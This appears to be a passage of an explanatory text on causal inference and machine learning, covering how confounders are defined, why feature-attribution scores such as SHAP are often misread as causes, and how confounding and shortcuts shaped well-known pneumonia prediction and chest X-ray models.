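Adjusting for a variable can increase bias even if the variable blocks a back-door path. Suppose C₁ affects the exposure, the outcome and C₂, and C₂ affects the exposure. Adjusting for C₂ blocks the back-door path that runs through both variables, but the path through C₁ alone stays open. In VanderWeele and Shpitser's numerical example, the true risk difference is 0.25, and adjusting for C₂ moves the estimate slightly further away, from 0.267 to 0.269. Adjusting for C₁ removes the need to adjust for C₂.

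Defining a confounder as a member of every minimally sufficient adjustment set is too strict. In the diagram A ← C₁ ← C₂ → Y, adjusting for either C₁ or C₂ alone removes the confounding, so neither belongs to every such set. Under this definition neither is a confounder, even though the comparison is confounded.

The definition based on reducing bias depends on the effect measure, because errors can cancel in one measure but not in another. VanderWeele and Shpitser construct a population in which the risk would be 0.3 if everyone were exposed and 0.2 if no one were, while the observed risks are 0.4 and 0.3. The true and observed risk differences are both 0.1, so adjusting for the common cause does not reduce bias in the risk difference. However, the true risk ratio is 1.5, while the observed ratio is 1.33.

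Of the candidate definitions, only membership of some minimally sufficient set meets both requirements, and VanderWeele and Shpitser adopt it. They call a variable that can reduce bias but never remove it a *surrogate confounder*. The published article also tests a sixth candidate, a version of the change-in-estimate rule, which fails both requirements. The preprint, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2011), *On the definition of a confounder*, left this rule out of its five candidates because of M-bias and the behaviour of odds ratios.

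Under the surviving definition, a confounder need not be a common cause. In A ← C₁ ← C₂ → Y, C₁ affects the outcome only through the exposure, but it is a confounder because adjusting for it alone removes the confounding. The M-structure contains no confounders because no adjustment is needed. If an analyst adjusts for C, however, U₁ and U₂ become confounders conditional on C.

### The disjunctive cause criterion

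Few investigators can draw a full causal diagram, so in practice they need to know how much causal knowledge is enough. A popular rule is to adjust only for the common causes of exposure and outcome. Guo and colleagues show that this rule works if investigators have measured every relevant covariate, but can fail otherwise. Suppose income affects whether people take a drug and what they eat, and diet affects the disease. If the investigators recorded diet but not income, adjusting for diet would remove the confounding, but the rule would leave diet out because diet doesn't affect who takes the drug.

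In 2011 VanderWeele and Shpitser proposed the *disjunctive cause criterion*, which adjusts for every measured pre-treatment covariate that causes the exposure, the outcome, or both. It includes diet in the example above and excludes C in the M-structure, because C causes neither the exposure nor the outcome. They proved that, assuming faithfulness, if any subset of the measured covariates is sufficient, the set selected by the criterion is sufficient too. Adjusting for everything requires the stronger condition that the complete set of measured covariates be sufficient. In the M-structure the complete set is C alone, which is not sufficient, although the empty set is.

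To use the criterion, an investigator has to judge whether each covariate affects the exposure or the outcome, but does not need to know how the covariates affect one another or include unmeasured variables in a causal diagram. The guarantee holds only if some subset of the measured covariates is sufficient to control for confounding, which is probably not the case in most studies other than randomised trials.

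VanderWeele amended the criterion in 2019 with this situation in mind. One amendment is to leave out *instrumental variables*, which affect the exposure and have no other connection with the outcome. Adjusting for them makes estimates less precise and can also amplify bias. Suppose A = Z + U + noise and Y = U + noise, where Z is an instrument, U is an unmeasured common cause and every term has variance 1. The true effect of A on Y is zero. The estimate is 0.33 without adjusting for Z and 0.5 with adjustment, because holding Z fixed removes variation in the exposure that is unrelated to U.

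The other amendment is to include proxies for unmeasured common causes, even if the proxies themselves cause nothing. Suppose A, Y and a proxy P each equal an unmeasured variable U plus independent noise with the same variance as U. Adding P lowers the estimated effect of A on Y from 0.5 to 0.33, which is closer to the true effect of zero.

A proxy and the C of an M-structure look alike in the data, since both are effects of unmeasured variables and both are associated with exposure and outcome. To tell them apart, an investigator has to decide which unmeasured variables affect the covariate. Ding and Miratrix show that, in their linear model, if the two attitudes are correlated and only one of them affects seat-belt use, adjusting for seat-belt use never increases the bias. If both attitudes affect it, the result depends on the strength and direction of their correlation.

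## Customer renewals: reading feature attributions as causes

To estimate a causal effect, an investigator has to decide whether to adjust for each variable. Many analysts now skip this step. They train a machine-learning model to predict the outcome from every variable they have, then look at which variables mattered most. *Feature attribution* scores each input, or feature, by its contribution to a prediction. The scores describe the model, but people often read them as a list of causes.

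The best-known scores are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularised them for machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. The calculation starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the features of one case in some order, and records how much the expected prediction changes as each is revealed. A feature's score is its average change over all possible orders:

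φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

Here n is the number of features, R is an ordering of the features, S_R is the set of features that come before i in that ordering, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The scores add up to the difference between this case's prediction and the average prediction.

In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP score is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its coefficient times its distance from its mean. If each sales call adds 0.03 to the prediction and the average customer gets two calls, a customer who got none has a score of −0.06. The score is negative because the customer got fewer calls than average, so it doesn't show that calls do harm. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked at 150 business papers that used SHAP or the similar method LIME, and found that 42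 percent drew conclusions about the data and not just the model. In its simulations, the scores often had the wrong sign even when the true relationship was linear and the features were independent. Dividing each SHAP score by the feature's distance from its mean reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

### A subscription business with known causes

Confounding would mislead readers of the scores even if the signs were right. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues, demonstrates this with an invented company. They wrote a program that generates 10,000 customers, so they know the true effect of every feature. They trained XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, to predict from eight features whether a customer renews a subscription. The program also generates two variables that the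 model never receives, which are how much the customer needs the product and how many bugs they ran into.

| Feature | Pattern in the model | True effect on renewal | Common causes | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None | Product need, bugs faced, monthly usage | Only usage |
| Discount | Bigger discount, fewer renewals | Slightly positive | Product need | No |
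| Ad spend | More spending, more renewals | None | Monthly usage, last upgrade | Yes |
| Economy | Better economy, more renewals | Positive | None | – |
| Sales calls | Positive, but too weak | Positive | None | – |

Customers who need the product use it more, so they run into more bugs, and they are also more likely to report the bugs they find. They renew more often because they need the product. Reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and running into one slightly lowers the chance of renewal. A manager who read the attribution scores as effects would wrongly conclude that more bugs would increase renewals.

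The sales staff give larger discounts to customers who seem less interested. These customers often leave anyway, so discounts look harmful, even though a customer with a given need is slightly more likely to renew with a larger discount.

The company spends more on advertising to heavy users and customers with a recent upgrade. Usage and recent upgrades raise renewals, but advertising does not. Both common causes were among the model's inputs, yet ad spend was still one of the strongest predictors. XGBoost penalises complexity, so it tends to rely on one feature that summarises two others. Including a confounder as an input is therefore not the same as adjusting for it. Mistaking ad spend for a cause of renewals is also harder to notice than the error about bugs, because people expect advertising to work.

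The model got the effect of the economy right, because in the program the economy is independent of all the other features and of product need.

The model can still forecast well. A finance team can use it to estimate next year's revenue as long as the sales staff keep giving discounts to the same kinds of customers.

### How an omitted variable reverses a sign

A linear model is enough to reproduce the discount error by hand. Let X be the discount, U the customer's need and Y a renewal score:

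Y = βX + γU + noise

The noise is unrelated to X and U. An analyst without data on U regresses Y on X alone, and the slope is

Cov(X, Y)/Var(X) = [β·Var(X) + γ·Cov(X, U)]/Var(X) = β + γδ

where δ = Cov(X, U)/Var(X) is the slope from a regression of U on X. Suppose the true effect β is 0.2, need raises the score by γ = 1 per unit, and customers with one more unit of discount have half a unit less need on average, so δ = −0.5. The analyst gets 0.2 + 1 × (−0.5) = −0.3. The sign reverses whenever γδ has the opposite sign to β and is larger in size.

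The imbalance is far greater in the program by Dillon and colleagues. Increasing the discount by ten percentage points raises the log odds of renewal by 0.035. But customers whose discounts are ten points larger have a need about 0.66 units lower, which by itself lowers the log odds by about 0.83.

Textbooks call γδ *omitted-variable bias*, but the algebra only requires X and U to be correlated. If U were a mediator, as blood pressure is in Simpson's table, γδ would be an indirect effect and −0.3 would be the correct total effect.

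### Where double machine learning helps

When an analyst has measured the common causes, *double machine learning* can adjust for them without assuming that their influence is linear. Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues published the method in 2018. It has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the exposure from the possible confounders.
2. Train another model to predict the outcome from the same variables.
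3. Regress the errors of the outcome model on the errors of the exposure model.

The last step uses only the variation in the exposure that the confounders do not explain. Dillon and colleagues applied the method to ad spend, with the other seven features as controls, and correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). The method worked because the data include both common causes and the program adds a little randomness to ad spend. Without that randomness, the last step would have almost no variation to use.

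For discounts, the same procedure gave a large negative effect. The data do not include product need, and controlling for the seven other features cannot fully make up for that. Some of them, such as monthly usage, are proxies for product need, but controlling for a proxy removes only part of the bias. In the linear example, suppose X and U each have variance 1 and the analyst measures U plus independent noise of the same variance. Controlling for this proxy changes δ from −0.5 to −0.29 and the estimate from −0.3 to −0.09, which is closer to the true effect of 0.2 but still has the wrong sign. Dillon and colleagues conclude that the company would need an experiment, or something that works like one, such as an eligibility rule with a sharp cut-off.

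With real data, there is no data-generating program to check an estimate against. Gupta and Surendran (2025), in *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail*, estimated how unresponsive sellers affect a retailer's sales. When they controlled only for negative customer perception, unresponsiveness seemed to raise sales. When they also controlled for underperforming and out-of-stock products, it seemed to lower sales. They call the negative sign correct because they expected it. It is more plausible, but another control could reverse it again. Unresponsive sellers probably also cause negative perceptions, in which case perception is a mediator and controlling for it removes part of the effect from the estimate.

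Dillon and colleagues think it is generally safer to control for a feature when in doubt, because controlling for too much tends to hide or split real effects, while controlling for too little tends to produce effects that don't exist. This is reasonable for mediators, but controlling for a collider can also produce an effect that doesn't exist, as controlling for weight loss did in the invented dieting study.

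### Sales calls, interactions and the Table 2 fallacy

Two features can contain nearly the same information even when neither confounds the analyst's question. The program counts every sales call as one interaction with the customer and adds a few other interactions at random. XGBoost could use either feature and gave most of the credit to interactions, so it underestimated the effect of sales calls. An extra call actually raises the log odds of renewal by about 0.27: 0.035 directly, 0.105 through the interaction and about 0.13 by increasing the customer's need.

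Nothing in the program influences who gets a call, so the effect of sales calls is not confounded. Interactions are a mediator, so the remedy is to leave them out of the model. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, its scores were closer to the true effect.

Sales calls confound the effect of interactions on renewal because they influence both. An analyst estimating the total effect of interactions therefore has to control for sales calls. Estimating the total effect of sales calls requires a separate model that doesn't control for interactions.

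Epidemiologists call the corresponding mistake in regression the *Table 2 fallacy*. Medical papers often describe their participants in Table 1 and list all the coefficients of a regression in Table 2. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) uses causal diagrams to show how readers go wrong when they treat these coefficients as the same kind of effect.

Suppose the analyst in the linear example can measure need, and that need lowers the discount by 0.5 per unit. A regression on both variables gives the discount a coefficient of 0.2, which is its total effect. Need gets a coefficient of 1, but its total effect is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, because customers with more need get smaller discounts. If something unmeasured, such as income, influenced both need and renewal, the coefficient for need would also be confounded, but the discount's coefficient would still equal its total effect.

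*Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that a regression applies one adjustment set to all its variables, although each may need a different one. According to *Reflection on modern methods*, estimating the effect of another exposure generally requires another model. A bar chart of one model's SHAP scores has the same limitation as a table of one regression's coefficients, and its automatic ranking makes comparing features even more tempting.

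### Changing the prediction and changing the outcome

Entering a larger discount into the renewal model lowers the predicted chance of renewal, even though giving the customer a larger discount would raise the actual chance. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) separates these two effects formally by using different symbols for a real feature and for the number fed into the algorithm. The number always causes the algorithm's output, regardless of the causal relations in the real world.

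The distinction matters for the definition of v(S). To compute an expected prediction when only some features are known, the analyst must fill in the others. *Conditional* Shapley values fill them in from cases that match on the known features. *Interventional* Shapley values, also called marginal, fill them in from all cases:

- conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]
- interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

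Janzing and colleagues compare the conditional and interventional versions using a model that returns its first input and ignores the second. The two inputs are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the expected prediction under the conditional version is 0.5 if neither input is known and 1 if either is known. The second input therefore adds 0.5 if it is revealed first and nothing if it is revealed second, so its score is the average, 0.25, even though the model ignores it. Under the interventional version, the second input scores 0 and the first scores 0.5.

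Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is the right one. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional version and used the interventional version as an easier approximation, so on this view their approximation was better than their definition. Janzing and colleagues also ran tests on linear models, in which interventional scores came closer to β(x − μ). But the interventional version computes that same formula for a linear model, so the tests illustrate their choice of definition but are not independent evidence for it.

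Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model. They trained a model to predict default on loans, and changed each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average value. The predicted risk fell much further when they chose the features by interventional scores. (This is the predicted risk. The experiment did not measure whether anyone would be more likely to repay.)

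A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares little about any particular model. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes and computed an artificial drug response from 40 of them. They fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional scores spread credit over the whole group, so they found more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did. Interventional scores also found more when the researchers switched to a model that spreads credit across correlated genes, and fitting that model took seconds instead of six hours.

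"True to the data" here means true to the associations in the data. In the gene experiment, associations identified causes because the researchers had computed the response from measured genes, so there was no hidden common cause. In the renewal data, conditional scores would give ad spend a nonzero score even if the model did not use it. Chen and colleagues show the same effect in a model of five-year mortality, where body mass index got a score although it was not an input. They suggest using this effect to check whether a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that its developers left out.

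*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) criticizes both versions. The conditional version requires a further model of how the features are related. The interventional version requires evaluating the model on combinations of feature values that never occur, such as a customer with four sales calls and no interactions.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes applying the *do* operator to the real features, so that a feature's score includes its effects through other features. In the example with two equal inputs, the second input gets 0.25 if it causes the first, and 0 if the first causes it or if they share a common cause. Which of the two earlier answers this method gives therefore depends on the causal diagram. According to *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026), the older interventional version misses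 indirect effects, and the older conditional version lets an effect change the distribution of its own cause. But even a causal Shapley value explains the prediction f, not the outcome Y, so ad spend could still get credit for raising the predicted chance of renewal.

Researchers have not settled on one version of Shapley scores. Widely used software now defaults to the interventional version, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that every paper state which version it computes. This applies to scores of zero too, because their meaning depends entirely on the choice of value function v, as *Null importance* (2026) explains. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are highly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and that switching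 to conditional scores does not help.

### Suppressor variables

A feature can get a high score even if it has no association with the outcome at all. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an example in which X₂ is independent of Y, and

X₁ = Y − X₂

The best model is X₁ + X₂, which recovers Y exactly. X₂ is a *suppressor variable*, meaning that it contains no information about Y but lets the model remove noise from X₁. A more realistic case is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since blood pressure rises with age, a model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading.

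Let Y and X₂ be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and take a case with X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 1, so the prediction is 1. The interventional version gives the whole score to X₂ and nothing to X₁. Under the conditional version, neither feature alone changes the expected prediction from 0, but together they raise it to 1, so each gets 0.5. Haufe and colleagues list many other popular methods that give credit to suppressors, including LIME and permutation importance, which measures the drop in accuracy from shuffling a feature. Keeping only the highest-ranked features does not solve the problem either, according to *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023).

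Haufe and colleagues want a score to be non-zero only if the feature is associated with the outcome. Someone who wants to know how the program works could reply that X₂ should have a non-zero score, since adding 1 to that input adds 1 to the output. But raising X₂ by 1 in the real world also lowers X₁ by 1, so the output stays the same. The distinction matters in hiring, where a model with a large weight on sex may be discriminating, or may be using sex to remove a difference between men and women from some other measurement. The score is the same in both cases.

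X₂ also meets the three-part checklist for a confounder of the effect of X₁ on Y, and adjusting for it changes the coefficient of X₁ from 0.5 to 1. But X₂ is not a common cause of anything, and the true effect of X₁ on Y is zero because Y causes X₁.

### Scoring the confounding itself

Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *ConfoundingSHAP*, use Shapley values to divide up the confounding in a comparison instead of a prediction. The players are the covariates that investigators measured before a treatment. For each set S of covariates, the remaining bias is

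b(S) = (average treated–untreated difference after adjusting for S) − (average difference after adjusting for all covariates)

and v(S) = −b(S). The scores then add up to the bias of the crude comparison. In Simpson's table, the crude difference in survival is 0 and the adjusted one is 0.044, so sex gets a score of −0.044. Post-treatment blood pressure would get the same score if an analyst entered it, since the numbers are the same. Only the requirement that covariates precede the treatment keeps it out.

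Ordinary SHAP scores for an estimated treatment effect measure how much each variable shifts the estimated effect, rather than how much confounding it causes. Brockschmidt and colleagues simulate a strong confounder that makes treatment more likely and raises the outcome by the same amount with or without treatment. Because this variable does not change the size of the effect, ordinary SHAP can miss it. ConfoundingSHAP gives it the largest score.

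The method also worked in their other tests. With 17 simulated covariates, the five true confounders consistently ranked highest. In data from a randomised HIV trial, all scores were close to zero, and when the researchers replaced the treatment and outcome with confounded artificial ones, the confounders they had chosen got the largest scores. In an observational study of 5,735 critically ill patients, a severity-of-illness score ranked high, which is plausible, though nobody knows the true answer.

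The scores need careful reading when biases cancel. In one example with no treatment effect, the crude comparison is correct, but adjusting for only one of two covariates gives a bias of 0.10 or 0.33, depending on which one. The covariates' scores are 0.12 and −0.12. An analyst who looked only at the crude bias would miss both confounders, and adjusting for only the covariate with the larger score would make the estimate worse.

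Brockschmidt and colleagues say that the scores do not guarantee that an adjustment set is sufficient. Small samples, errors in the fitted models and too few comparable treated and untreated people can all distort them. Exact scores for 11 covariates took more than seven hours to compute, and approximate scores for 200 covariates were less reliable.

The method's main limit is that it assumes adjusting for all measured covariates gives the correct effect, so any bias in that adjustment carries over to the scores. In an M-structure, the crude comparison is correct and adjusting for C biases it, but the method would treat the crude comparison as biased and attribute the bias to C. In the renewal data, the method would use the negative estimate that remains after controlling for all the measured features as the reference value for the effect of a large discount. The scores would divide the gap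 between that estimate and the crude one among the measured features, leaving out product need because it is unmeasured.

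## Pneumonia and chest X-rays: a mediator and a common cause under one name

Dillon and colleagues could check their renewal model against known causes, but researchers who predict illness need medical knowledge to work out why a feature is predictive. People often blame confounding for the misleading patterns in two well-known medical models. One model gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death, because hospitals had treated such patients intensively. The other detected pneumonia on chest X-rays partly by recognising the hospital. Only the hospital pattern is confounding in the structural sense.

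### Asthma and the risk of dying

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of predicting which patients would die. The data covered 14,199 adult inpatients at 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988, with 46 features for each, such as age, blood tests and any history of asthma. About 11 percent of them died.

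One of the methods learned if-then rules. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recall in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one rule gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

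The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. They had presumably learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it by inspecting them. The researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients because they could correct its weight on asthma by hand. They also knew how to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, but worried that it might have learned similar patterns they had not noticed. For example, pregnant women might also get aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home.

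Caruana and colleagues later fitted a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect every part. Its AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Guessing would give 0.5. The model again linked asthma to lower risk, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

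The causal diagram has two paths from asthma to death:

- asthma → intensive care → death
- asthma → death

The first path lowers the risk and the second raises it. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner, which gives a third path. Care is a mediator on the first path, as blood pressure was in the second version of Simpson's table. Some invented numbers show how the paths combine.

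| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Share who get intensive care | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Risk of death with intensive care | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Risk of death with ordinary care | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Overall risk of death | 0.078 | 0.111 |

Asthma doubles the risk of death at each level of care, but patients with asthma have a lower risk overall. If nothing influences both asthma and death, and doctors keep treating patients the same way, the risk difference of −0.033 is the total effect of asthma.

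### Forecasting deaths and choosing whom to admit

The asthma pattern is useful for forecasting. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions. An insurer needs the death rate among patients with asthma under the care they usually receive, P(death | asthma), which is 0.078 in the example. A doctor considering sending a patient home needs P(death | do(home care), asthma), which is at least 0.24 if home care is no better than ordinary care. Sending patients with asthma home because their predicted risk is low would deprive them of the care that lowers their risk.

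Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, stated that they had to assume low-risk inpatients would be no more likely to die if treated at home, because their database contained only inpatients. With one setting, their rules classified 1,521 of 4,352 test patients as low risk, and 15 of these died, a death rate of 1 percent under hospital care. Testing on more inpatients would make that rate more precise but would not show the death rate for patients treated at home, so the researchers planned to evaluate the rules on data that included outpatients.

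The exposure in the admission question is care, not asthma. Asthma and the severity of the pneumonia each influence both care and death, so they are common causes that an analyst must adjust for when estimating the effect of care. The analyst also needs a record of the care each patient received, which none of the 46 features provides.

This limits what repairs can achieve. In the invented example, deleting the asthma feature or retraining without the asthma patients would give those patients a predicted risk of at most 0.111, less than half of 0.24. Deletion would also be incomplete, because another feature counts the patient's diseases, including asthma. Recording every asthma patient as having died would get them all admitted but would ruin the risk estimate. Caruana and colleagues suggest removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Redrawing seems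 the better choice for admissions, but the size of the increase would then come from an expert rather than the data.

Part of the asthma pattern may come from selective admission rather than from an effect of asthma. If doctors admit asthma patients with mild pneumonia but admit others only when it is severe, admission depends on both asthma and severity, which makes it a collider. Asthma inpatients would then have milder pneumonia on average than other inpatients. The recorded signs of severity would account for some of this difference, but a database without outpatients cannot show how much remains.

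### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2 percent at Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2 percent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 percent at Indiana University's network. The researchers trained neural networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested them on new images. The table gives the AUCs.

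| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested on the two hospitals' images separately. Most of the difference comes from ranking Mount Sinai images above NIH images. Mount Sinai supplied 91 percent of the pneumonia images and 20 percent of the others, so a rule that ranks images by hospital alone, with Mount Sinai first, has an AUC of about (1 + 0.91 − 0.20)/2 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on the test images.

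The hospital is a common cause of pneumonia and the image (pneumonia ← hospital → image). Most Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to be moved to the radiology department, while Indiana's were all from outpatients. The hospital also affects the image through its equipment and the metal tokens technicians use to mark left and right. Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 percent of NIH and Mount Sinai images.

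To find out whether the pneumonia networks used this information, Zech and colleagues sampled 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. With a pneumonia rate of 5 percent at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. With 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, it rose to 0.899 at the same hospitals but fell to 0.641 at Indiana. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. Because the overall rate of pneumonia and the number of patients were the same each time, this is strong evidence that the networks used the information.

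The Indiana comparison is less precise because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The network trained on all the Mount Sinai and NIH images scored highest of the three networks at Indiana, so its large drop from 0.931 does not mean that combining hospitals made it worse. Zech and colleagues counted a Mount Sinai image as pneumonia if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. The hospital therefore influenced the label as well as the disease.

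Within Mount Sinai, a network could classify portable scans as coming from a ward or the emergency department with perfect accuracy. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 percent, compared with 32.8 percent in the emergency department), and the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. But some patients are on a ward because they have pneumonia, so the ward is partly a mediator between disease and image.

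Chest tubes are a clearer case. Doctors insert a tube to treat a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), and the tube shows up on later X-rays. A network that relies on tubes to detect pneumothorax may miss patients who have just arrived at an emergency department and have no tube yet. Zech and colleagues point out that such a network may still generalise well, because hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax this way. Testing at another hospital can therefore miss a pattern that comes from treatment, like the asthma pattern, even though it can expose one that comes from the hospital.

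### Shortcuts in recent X-ray models

Researchers now often call such patterns *shortcuts*. Chest tubes are still a concern, although results vary between models. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network that detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.940 on images with tubes and 0.770 on images without. They tested MedCLIP, a model pretrained on X-rays and medical text, and found a much smaller gap (0.840 and 0.812). They still see signs of a shortcut in how the model's confidence rises in its later layers. This evidence is weak, partly because the tube labels for images without pneumothorax came from another model. Three of the five images they inspected were labeled "no drain" although a tube was visible.

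*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports that networks trained on NIH images now rank patients fairly well elsewhere. The average AUC of one network fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on one outside dataset and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on another. But thresholds chosen at NIH transferred badly. On the first outside dataset, the network detected less than 1 percent of oedema cases (fluid in the lungs), down from 42 percent. Its AUC for oedema was still above 0.82, so a hospital that checked only the AUC would not notice the drop.

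A model may encode which scanner took an image without using that information in its diagnosis. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) therefore measures encoding and use separately. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends testing whether a model uses a suspected factor by changing that factor while keeping the clinical content fixed. *RoentMod*, a model that edits chest X-rays, makes such tests possible.

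### What machine-learning researchers call a confounder

In machine learning, "confounder" often means any variable that is correlated with both the input and the label and that the researcher wants the model to ignore. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, define confounds as variables suspected of sharing an unwanted effect with the features and the target, and state that this definition does not imply causality.

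The looser usage can cover two different variables in the same study. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and call patients' sex the confounder, but the confounder in their causal diagram is a separate variable that affects both sex and effusion. They selected the training images so that 95 percent showed either women without effusion or men with it, so the strong association between sex and effusion came from selection on a common effect, which neither use of the term describes.

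Researchers remove such variables in several ways:

- *Regressing out* fits a linear model that predicts each feature from the confounder, and keeps only the residuals.
- *Rebalancing* or reweighting gives more weight to rare combinations, such as women with effusion, until the confounder and the label are no longer associated in the training data.
- *Adversarial training* adds a second classifier that tries to predict the confounder from the network's internal representation, and trains the network to make that classifier fail.
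- *Disentanglement* splits the representation into a part for the label and a part for the confounder, and penalises any dependence between them.

Müller and Berens tested rebalancing, adversarial training and disentanglement on images in which they had reversed the association between sex and effusion. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, and adversarial training gave 0.64. Rebalancing, the simplest method, gave 0.84, and the best combination of rebalancing and disentanglement gave only 0.01 more.

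Adversarial training penalizes a model for encoding the confounder, which conflicts with predicting the label when the two are associated. In these training data, a perfect effusion detector would be penalized because its output would also predict a patient's sex correctly 95 percent of the time. This may explain part of the method's poor result, but not all of it, since adding rebalancing raised its AUC only to 0.72.

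### Removing a common cause, a mediator or a collider

Whether removing a variable helps depends on its causal role. Let X be a feature, Y the outcome and Z the variable that the analyst regresses out of X. In the table, every noise term and every variable that does not depend on another has variance 1.

| Role of Z | How the data arise | True effect of X on Y | Slope before removal | Slope after removal |
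|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | X = Z + noise, Y = 0.5X + Z + noise | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mediator | Z = X + noise, Y = 0.5X + 0.5Z + noise | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Collider | Z = X + Y + noise, X and Y independent | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Removing the common cause gives the true effect. Removing the mediator changes the slope by exactly the same amount, but discards the half of the effect that runs through Z. Removing the collider creates an association between two unrelated variables. Rebalancing the collider data until Y and Z are independent also creates one, with a slope of −0.33.

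Removing a mediator can still be useful if the analyst wants to know what would happen without it. In the invented asthma example, comparing patients with the same care shows that asthma doubles the risk, which a doctor deciding on admission needs to know. A hospital that wants to find untreated pneumothorax should want a network that ignores chest tubes. Fluid in the lungs, like a chest tube, is an effect of disease that shows up on X-rays, but ignoring it would make many diagnoses worse.

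Other variables, such as the direction of the X-ray beam, carry some information about both illness and local habits. Technicians often send the beam from front to back, rather than back to front, when patients are too ill to stand. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trained a network to ignore the beam's direction, and the network's predictions at outside hospitals improved. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns that forcing a model to ignore such a variable can remove a shortcut, a legitimate signal or both.

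### When removal adds information

Hamdan and colleagues found that regressing out a confounder can leak information about it into the features. Suppose a yes-or-no feature, coded 1 or 0, is present in 60 percent of people with depression and 50 percent of people without it. Regressing out depression subtracts 0.6 from the feature for the first group and 0.5 for the second, leaving values of 0.4 and −0.6 for people with depression and 0.5 and −0.5 for everyone else. The feature's linear correlation with depression is now zero, but a decision tree can identify exactly who has depression from its value.

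As an extreme test, they regressed the label itself out of every feature in ten standard datasets, which should have made the features less useful. Predictions did get worse with logistic regression, but random forests, which combine many decision trees, improved on seven of the ten datasets.

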